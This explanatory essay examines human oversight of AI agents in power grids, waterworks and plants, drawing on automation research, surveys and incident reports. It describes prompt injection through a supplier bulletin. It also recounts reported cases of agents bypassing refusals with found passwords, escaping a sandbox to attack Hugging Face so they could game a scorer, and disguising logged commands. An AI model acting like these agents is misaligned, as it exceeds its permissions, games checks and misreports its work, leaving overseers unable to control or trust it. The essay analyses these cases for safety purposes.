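The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. They also install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its performance.

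Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it, so automation removes the practice that would prepare them to take over. They need more skill than usual when they take over, because something unusual has probably happened. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may still have the skills they gained from running it by hand, but later generations will not. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice.

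People lose skills over months or years, but their attention can fade within half an hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional jump of two steps at once. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

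Most control-room work is less dull than watching a dial for a double jump, but having more to do can make monitoring worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task with several jobs at once. Software monitored the engines, and the participants had to notice when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the software's failures if its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths if its reliability kept changing. People with no other jobs caught nearly all the failures. The participants were not professional pilots, but the result suggests that an operator with other duties may stop checking an agent that behaves consistently.

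### Taking over

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to regain situation awareness. An operator who has spent the morning adjusting a pump knows that demand is high and one valve is sticking, but a supervisor who has only watched the agent adjust it may have to work this out while the tank fills.

Driving simulators provide some of the clearest measurements of how quickly people can take over from automation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 after reading. The range matters more than the median because a design that allows ten seconds would fail the slowest drivers. These times cover only taking back control of a car, and understanding a disturbed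 power grid could take far longer.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 shows that even trained people can fail badly when they take over from an automated system. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the fault in the readings lasted about a minute at most. But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

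The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Their instruments also misled them. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. More practice might therefore not have been enough without clearer information.

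The autopilot was conventional automation, not an AI agent, and it disconnected as its designers intended. An agent that hands control to a person whenever it becomes uncertain would put that person in the same situation, taking over with little warning, in conditions the software could not handle, and possibly with the same faulty data.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Since neither advance tests nor a check of the final result will catch every error, someone has to follow the agent as it works. But agents produce plans, tool commands and explanations faster than people can read them, so supervisors start approving them without much thought. Because supervisors no longer do the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. A better agent needs fewer corrections,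 so its supervisors get even less practice.

Training an agent on its supervisors' approvals can make this worse, because tired supervisors may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent might also learn which failures its supervisors are unlikely to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or by using other sources in place of ones they could not open.

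Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming and office work. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on programmers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive.

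Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to control rooms, since she was writing about process plants. Operators could also develop approval fatigue if their company gives them the same stream of requests that programmers receive. The essay study is much weaker evidence, because writing an essay has little in common with diagnosing a pump.

Control rooms have some advantages over programming teams. Operators usually work in shifts with set procedures, and many train in simulators. A learned controller's output may be a single number that an operator can compare with a known limit, whereas a coding agent may change dozens of files. But a programmer who sees an agent make mistakes every day has a reason to keep checking, while an operator may go a year without seeing a serious one.

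The operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant grew comfortable with their AI over time. They may have learned that it was reliable, or just stopped checking it. The plant's managers could find out by testing whether the operators still notice a bad valve setting. The training loop is less of a concern for a controller like this, provided that it learns from plant readings and not from approvals, than for the proposed grid assistants that would learn from operators' responses.

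Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. To settle the question, studies would need to follow the same operators for months or years and compare those who supervise agents with those who still do the work themselves.

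They also argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because a tired person may not read them and an explanation can be wrong.

### When stepping in makes things worse

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. While the automation worked properly, a higher degree of it improved the joint performance of people and software at routine work and reduced people's workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to perform worse and to have poorer situation awareness. This disadvantage was most likely to appear once the software went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do.

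More automation can therefore improve results on most days but make rare failures worse. Suppose it prevents ten losses of £1,000 each year but fails once in 20 years. It saves £200,000 between failures, so it is worth having only if the operators' loss of readiness adds less than £200,000 to the cost of the failure. A building's cooling system could meet this condition, but a chemical plant might not unless separate safety equipment limited the damage.

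The finding is a good argument against asking supervisors to adjust an agent's routine commands, but a weaker one for removing supervisors altogether. They matter most during failures, which is when high automation did harm in the experiments. A reasonable compromise is to leave routine control to a well-tested agent, define the conditions in which a person must step in, and prepare people for those conditions.

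### Could the plant run by hand?

The annual survey of industrial control security that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November 2026 suggested that only 15% of industrial organisations can operate manually for more than 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition used this widely repeated figure in a report to policymakers, as The IT Nerd (2026) noted in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

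*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control systems. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said partially capable, 40% did not know, and the remaining 11% gave other answers. The survey doesn't show that 85% of plants would have to stop, because most of that 85% reported partial capability or did not know. The most worrying result may be the 40% who did not know.

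These are respondents' own estimates, not test results. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, also notes that the survey's sponsors were seven security vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Losing central control to a cyberattack is harder to handle than switching off an AI agent, because a plant that loses only the agent can usually return to its conventional controllers.

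SANS separately asked senior executives what would happen if an attack fully compromised their office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. But only 58% of the executives' programmes required plant managers and frontline operators, the people who would run the plant by hand, to take part in incident exercises. The two groups are not directly comparable because there were fewer executives and they answered a different question.

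Water companies may be better prepared. In a SANS survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. The result does not show whether they could do so for 48 hours, and running a pump by hand for an afternoon is much easier than for a week. In another SANS survey, in 2023, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. Because the questions differ, the fall from 56% to 15% does not measure lost skill.

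Manual operation also depends on particular people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A third were introducing AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). This may help with today's shortage, but it could also remove the work that would train new staff to replace experienced ones.

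### Fewer and better-placed approvals

A company can let software check routine actions and save human attention for the ones that need judgement. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends automatic limits on commands and a flag for anything outside the normal range. A person would sign off only on changes that affect safety.

If such rules select 20 of the 1,000 daily actions for review, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each one. The reviewer might then catch 95% of harmful actions instead of 90%, while still wrongly stopping 5% of the good ones.

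| | Review all 1,000 | Review 20, rules select 90% of harmful actions | Review 20, rules select 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each review | 29 seconds | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Good actions wrongly stopped | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of stopping a harmful action | 90% | 86% | 94% |

Reviewing fewer actions saves a great deal of work in both cases, but it improves safety only if the rules are good at finding the harmful ones. A company should therefore also have someone examine a random sample of the other 980 to learn what the rules miss.

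Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing related actions together. A planner who sees a week's maintenance as a whole may notice that two pumps will be out of service at once, but could miss this when reviewing each request separately.

### Friction, rotation and planted errors

Adding deliberate steps to the approval process makes a supervisor think before approving. Besides asking for the supervisor's own decision first, the software might ask what assumption the approval depends on. This works far better for a decision that can wait an hour, such as postponing a safety inspection, than for a line overload that must be handled within two minutes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If the question appears too often, people will probably learn to type whatever dismisses it.

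Rotating supervisors helps with fatigue, and Mackworth's results suggest the turns should be short. But each new person has to learn the current state of the plant. Changing supervisors every half-hour would mean 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift, and at three minutes each they would take 45 minutes. Two people who share a shift and alternate between monitoring and other work in the same room would lose less information.

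A company could test whether a supervisor catches errors by adding known mistakes to the agent's requests and blocking them from reaching the equipment. Airports already test security staff this way by showing them images of fictitious weapons among their X-rays. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the best estimate of the catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. A test this small can reveal serious inattention but can't confirm excellent performance. Planting mistakes also makes them less rare, which may keep supervisors alert.

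Companies could also look for supervisors who approve actions faster and faster even though the actions are no simpler. Records of review time are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and employees who know about them can wait before they click. Companies should also not pay supervisors by the number of actions they approve, since that would punish careful checking.

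### Practice without the agent

Operators can keep their skills by regularly doing the work themselves. If a company runs its plant without the agent one day in 30, it loses about a thirtieth of the agent's savings, so a 9% energy saving becomes 8.7%. Conventional controllers can run the plant on some of those days, but operators need to practise manual control to stay good at it. Where a mistake would be dangerous, they can practise in a simulator, including on faults that cause false instrument readings.

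SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. Among organisations that tested annually and included control systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are respondents' expectations, and organisations that test may be better run in other ways, so practice can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. A yearly exercise is too infrequent to keep every operator fluent in manual operation, especially in a plant with several shifts.

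### AI that helps to monitor

Software is well suited to watching for rare events because it doesn't get bored. According to Hinton, dedicated detection systems found 38% of the cyber incidents in the 2026 SANS survey, and human operators noticed 20%. These figures cover attacks, not agents' mistakes, and not every plant had a detection system, but they suggest that people and software can each help detect problems.

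Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and a monitoring program misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2%. If the program misses half of the actions that the reviewer misses, both miss 5%. The gain is smaller still if the reviewer checks less carefully because the program is there. A simple program that compares the agent's claims with sensor readings and raw logs may therefore be more useful than a second agent built on the same language model.

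A person also has to check the monitor's alarms. If it flags 5% of 1,000 good actions in a shift, the supervisor again has about 50 false alarms. Before adding a monitor, a company should work out how many alarms its staff can investigate properly and set the monitor's sensitivity to match. If that setting lets too many harmful actions through, the company should narrow the agent's permissions.

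## What happens when an agent is misled or exceeds its task?

An agent can make errors within its job, such as choosing a bad pump speed or power order. It can also cause harm because someone gave it false information, because its account allows far more than its task needs, or because it gets past an obstacle in a way nobody authorised. These causes need different remedies. Checking the sensors, for example, does not stop an agent from using an administrator's password it has found.

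### False readings and hidden instructions

The small water tank from the earlier example has a floor area of 10 m² and overflows at 5 m. The pump delivers 3 m³ a minute and households draw 2 m³, so the level rises by 0.1 m a minute. If an attacker freezes the level reading at 4 m, or a broken sensor sticks there, the agent has no reason to slow the pump, and the tank overflows ten minutes later.

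Software can catch this by checking whether the readings agree with one another. Water that enters the tank and doesn't leave must raise the level:

expected rise in five minutes = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area = (3 − 2) × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 m

The level should now read 4.5 m, so a reading of 4 m shows that something is wrong. But if the attacker also changes the outflow reading to 3, the expected rise is zero and all the readings agree while the tank fills. The check therefore works only if the attacker can't falsify both readings. Grid control centres compare voltages and power flows in a similar way and have the same weakness on a larger scale.

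Language-model agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, e-mail or web page that the agent will read. The model receives the company's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

Suppose the agent that schedules maintenance at the waterworks reads a supplier's service bulletin. Someone has hidden an instruction in it for software to mark the standby pump as inspected and close its repair order, and the agent does so. Two weeks later, the agent schedules an overhaul of the main pump. The standby pump fails during the overhaul, and a tank filled to 4 m empties in 20 minutes.

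Filters that look for planted instructions help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. It is safer to assume that some attempts will succeed and to require a technician's signature before any person or software can close a repair order on a pump.

### More access than the task needs

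Suppose an engineer at the waterworks asks an agent to correct a misspelt pump name on a screen. The job requires permission to edit one label, but the agent works through the engineer's account, which has permission to delete and replace the pumping station's entire configuration. The agent deletes the configuration and rebuilds it from a saved copy with the right spelling. That copy dates from before the company installed a shorter tank, so its set point of 6 m is too high for the new one. The pump runs until the float switch cuts its power, and households lose their water if nobody resets it in time.

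A 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025 may have started in much the same way. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report. The exact task the engineers gave Kiro and how they discovered the problem are therefore not publicly known.

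Amazon disputes this account and attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. But The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

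The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible and doesn't rule out the newspaper's claim that Kiro chose it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption, but it is harder to say whether a person would have. Most engineers would hesitate to delete a working system to make a change, although Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Either way, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

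### Getting past a refusal

An agent with narrow permissions can still exceed its task if it finds a way around them, even when nobody attacks the system and the request is harmless. Suppose a manager asks the agent at the waterworks for a report on pump vibration by 6 am, and the database of past readings rejects the agent's request. The agent finds a technician's password in an old handover note and uses it to log in to a computer at the pumping station. To release the readings, it restarts the computer, which also runs the pump. The pump stops, and the tank runs dry before the morning shift arrives.

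An OpenAI agent got past a refusal in this way on 18 June 2026, though without physical consequences. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending during an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found a way to make the site's server carry out its instructions without a password, read some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

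OpenAI discovered the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by e-mailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. They rated the impact as "low". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's e-mail.

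OpenAI's review followed a much larger incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws in practice software. The agents ran in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited.

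METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a server that supplied them with software packages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a flaw in the same server and used login details that people had accidentally published online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live system, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

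Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. With that knowledge, they could try to trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

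METR's account is the better supported of the two, but it has limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any important removals are marked in the text.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The behaviour had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent was filling in a spreadsheet during training. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not open the files it needed. The agent tried to break into the package server to get them.

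| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the tests and advised that the tests could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server, which agents had taken over | Responders took the server offline and blocked known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
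| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach that had begun on 11 July | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, but the alerts were misinterpreted. Control room staff could make the same mistake if an agent's odd behaviour looked like part of a test or a routine job.

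Some agents also tampered with the record of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made one command look like another, always on a small scale. A company investigating an incident therefore needs logs that the agent cannot write to, preferably from the equipment itself.

### Did these incidents affect essential services?

All three incidents affected IT systems, and none is known to have interrupted an essential service. Cost Explorer helps companies understand their bills, and Hugging Face serves software developers. The Medicare breach came closest because Medicare is an essential service, but the breached website was separate from the Medicare system and mainly supplied statistics to researchers. Australia's deputy prime minister said the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare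 web portal*.

None of the accounts describes physical harm, and there is no well-documented public case of an autonomous AI agent injuring someone or damaging equipment while running a power grid, waterworks or industrial plant. (Driverless cars have injured people, but they don't run the road network.) This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents have controlled such equipment for long, and the Medicare breach shows that an agent can get into a public body's systems without anyone there noticing.

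### What carries over to plants and grids?

Agents with wide permissions pose almost the same problem in critical infrastructure as they do elsewhere. Some companies in the SANS survey don't know whether their agents can send commands to equipment, and they may find out only after an agent has sent one.

The problem of slow detection would partly apply to a water company. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to connect it with its own agents. Water company staff would notice an overflowing tank the same day, though too late to prevent the overflow, and a less visible change, such as a deleted inspection date, could go unnoticed for as long as the Medicare breach did. Searching old records is also expensive, and by October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review. A water company would have far fewer records to search, but also fewer people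 who could interpret them.

Many plants are better protected because they keep the equipment that runs machinery separate from the internet and office IT. But OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out through the one server that everyone needed. A plant's equivalent might be a connection for software updates or a supplier's remote maintenance. The separation is only as secure as the weakest of these connections, unless that link can physically carry data in only one direction.

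Learned controllers with a narrow task, such as the one at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, cannot search for a password or log in to another computer, so the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents are almost irrelevant to them. The incidents matter much more for the language-model agents that vendors are now announcing for industrial sites, especially any that can use a general-purpose terminal. Hidden text can also corrupt the recommendations of an advisory tool that reads documents.

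Plants also have mechanical protections that websites lack, such as float switches, which an attacker can't disable with a stolen password. But recovery is harder in a plant, because damage such as a burst water main needs physical repair, whereas OpenAI could rebuild its compromised servers from clean software.

The OpenAI agents also ran under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models operated under reduced safeguards, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe, but METR did not check that claim. The spreadsheet case is a reason not to dismiss the incidents as a product of hacking tests, since that agent tried to break into a server during a task unrelated to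 security.

Nobody knows how often a deployed agent would behave like this. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents after searching records of billions of runs, so serious cases are probably very rare per run. But a rare event matters more when many companies use the same agent. Suppose an agent harmfully exceeds its task once in a million jobs, and a waterworks gives it 50 jobs a day. The waterworks would have one such incident every 55 years on average. If 1,000 waterworks used the agent this way, there would be about 18 incidents a year, yet most of them could truthfully report that they had never had a problem.

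## What happens when many agents act on one network?

If 1,000 waterworks used the same agent, their 18 incidents a year would mostly happen on different days, and each company could deal with its own. Agents on one network can also go wrong together, even if each has passed every test on its own. They may all respond to the same signal at once, react to one another, or have the same fault because they share a model or supplier.

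### When every charger starts at once

A charging app that waits for cheap night-time electricity is doing its job. But if 100,000 cars with 7 kW chargers all start when the price drops, demand jumps by

100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW

which is about the output of a fairly large gas power station. No charger has made a mistake.

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) simulates two local networks using charging data recorded in 96 British homes that followed their suppliers' night tariffs. When 20% to 30% of homes had an electric car, a new peak at about 1 am was roughly as high as the evening one. Above 30%, it was consistently higher, eventually reaching 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. Moving the cars closer to or further from the transformer made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem was when they charged.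 A single company scheduled all the charging, so a street with several charging companies might have a less sharp peak, though they would all be following similar prices.

Smart-meter data show a similar pattern. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland reports that in groups of homes that all have electric cars, the overnight peak is around four times the early evening peak. Most owners charge at home only two or three times a week, so the overnight peak could be even higher before a holiday weekend, when more of them plug in on the same night.

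### When agents correct the same problem twice

Suppose two companies' agents can each move power between two parallel lines. Line A carries 40 MW too much, and line B has 50 MW to spare. Either agent could fix this by moving 40 MW to line B. If both do so at the same time, they move 80 MW and overload line B, and both then try to correct the overload.

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 MW over its limit | 50 MW to spare |
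| Both agents move 40 MW to B | 40 MW to spare | 30 MW over |
| Both move 30 MW to A | 20 MW over | 30 MW to spare |
| Both move 20 MW to B | 20 MW to spare | 10 MW over |
| Both move 10 MW to A | At its limit | 10 MW to spare |

The lines settle in this example, but only after three overloads that a single agent would have avoided. Testing each order in a simulator first would not have helped, because each agent would have simulated only its own order.

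### RAND's simulated grid

The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models the grid as a game in which some players generate electricity and others buy it for groups of customers. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, which falls when total supply and demand don't match. At each turn, one randomly chosen player may change how much it generates or consumes. Players usually choose the best option they can see, but occasionally choose a poor one.

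Players with AI could choose any possible level of output or consumption, while players without it could consider only levels close to their current one. The team varied the number of AI players from one to twelve of each type and ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 turns.

With one AI player of each type, the grid's overall performance improved slowly and steadily. With a few of each (the paper is inconsistent about whether this means three or six), it improved faster and stayed high. As more AI players were added, it improved faster still, but a growing number of runs then dropped to a much lower level. In the basic version of the model, where every player had the full range of options, no run that settled at the low level recovered.

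Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the wide choice of actions. A player with the full range of actions can make a very large mistake, and the next player may be the wrong type to correct it, may have reached its own limits, or may make another mistake. When players have few options, their mistakes are small and the next player can usually make up for them. In the working paper, players without AI steady the grid, although RAND's popular summary describes them as struggling to respond to the others' moves.

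The team also tested three other advantages of AI: acting more often, losing contact with the network less often, and choosing the best option more reliably. None of them caused the decline. When the AI players could choose only nearby options, the grid was stable, but it performed far worse than it had with a few unrestricted AI players.

The simulation leaves out overloaded lines, failed substations and cascades, so its low level represents poor economic performance, not a blackout. The team could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Its "AI" is just a rule for choosing from a longer list, not a language model or learned controller. The paper is useful evidence that giving many players a wide range of actions can be dangerous, but it can't show how many AI operators a real grid could tolerate.

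### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Investors were already nervous that day when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to target sales of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

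High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began reselling them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A rule based on volume cannot distinguish this trading from real demand. If the traders' activity doubles the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 1,800 instead of 900, even though no new buyer has arrived.

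*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets then carried the disruption elsewhere within minutes. Some traders withdrew as the market dropped, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. The regulators, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, note that many firms also have their own trading pauses. A pause can be prudent for one firm, but if many firms pause at once, few buyers are left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the securities' values moments before.

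The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave new buyers time to place orders. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before, according to FIA, a futures industry association.

The comparison with infrastructure has limits. A market can stop for five seconds, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash, but operators can't pause a power grid or undo a blackout. A grid is safer in other ways. Its control centre has the authority and duty to keep it stable, while most traders have no duty to support a price. Power lines also take minutes to overheat, whereas nothing physical slows a falling share price. The selling program of 2010 also followed a fixed rule. The crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's actions, but it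 is weak evidence of how often AI agents would do so.

### Language-model agents that share a reserve

Agents can also damage a network slowly, by each taking a little too much from something they share. GovSim, a test from 2024, measures whether groups of language-model agents avoid this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which agents draw from a shared pool, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100 units. If five agents start with a full pool and each takes 10 units per round, the remaining 50 double to 100, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the pool starts the second round at 80 and the third at 40, which is too little for all five to take 12 again.

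*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the shared pool going in the original test, mostly because they failed to reason about long-term effects. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in an energy setting. Four copies of one model each ran a household with its own battery and access to a shared energy reserve, which refilled fastest when half full. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity service going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

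Together the households needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. In 180 runs with models from three companies, the agents kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least that much. In the hardest of the main settings it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, and the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Closing that gap would have required each household to save about 0.46 kWh of its nightly 10:

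(11 − 9.17) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.46 kWh

The agents met their own electricity needs at first but ran short later, and 93% to 99% of the backup electricity they needed came in the second half of the run. The failure was avoidable, since a separate calculation found a strategy that would have preserved the reserve. Allowing more reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for the Gemini model but did not help the GPT or Grok models.

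Two of the three models were small and inexpensive, and more capable ones might do better. The reserve also refilled more like a fish population than a battery, and real operators can talk to each other. The experiment is still a reason not to test agents only one at a time, since each request for energy looked reasonable on its own.

### One model, many operators

Suppose ten grid operators each use an agent that has a 1% chance of responding wrongly in an emergency. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same model and every error comes from a fault they share, they fail together in 1% of emergencies.

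| | Independent errors | One shared faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operator is wrong | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two or more are wrong | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten are wrong | Almost never | 1% |
| Average number of wrong operators | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is the same, so comparing error rates would not reveal the danger. A grid that can survive the loss of any one element should cope with most independent errors, but it may not survive ten at once. Even if the shared model caused only a tenth of each operator's errors, all ten operators would fail together about once in 1,000 emergencies.

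Agents built on different models can still fail together if they rely on the same data or services. Ten agents can make the same mistake if they all use one wrong weather forecast, and they can all stop at once if they run on the same cloud service. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

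### How a failure passes between sectors

Suppose a power cut hits a district at 6 pm. The waterworks has no generator, so its pumps stop and the small tank from the earlier examples empties in 20 minutes. Mobile phone masts switch to batteries that last two hours. At 8 pm the masts fail, and the grid's control centre loses contact with its repair crews and with any switches it controls over the mobile network. Crews have to drive to those switches, so the power cut lasts longer. If it lasts long enough, power stations that depend on the public water supply may have to shut down.

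Each company may have planned for the first few hours of its own outage without knowing how long the others' batteries last. An AI agent can add another dependency, because an agent that runs in a distant data centre may lose its connection during the emergency it should help with.

An agent that sees only one sector can also make a cascade worse. If it has to disconnect customers quickly, it may choose a large industrial site without knowing that the site pumps gas to a power station. Human operators made this mistake during the Texas storm of February 2021, when they cut off electricity to some gas facilities and further reduced the fuel reaching power stations. An agent needs a list of such sites that it must not disconnect, and someone has to keep the list up to date. No AI agent is known to have started a cascade between sectors.

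### Which remedies help?

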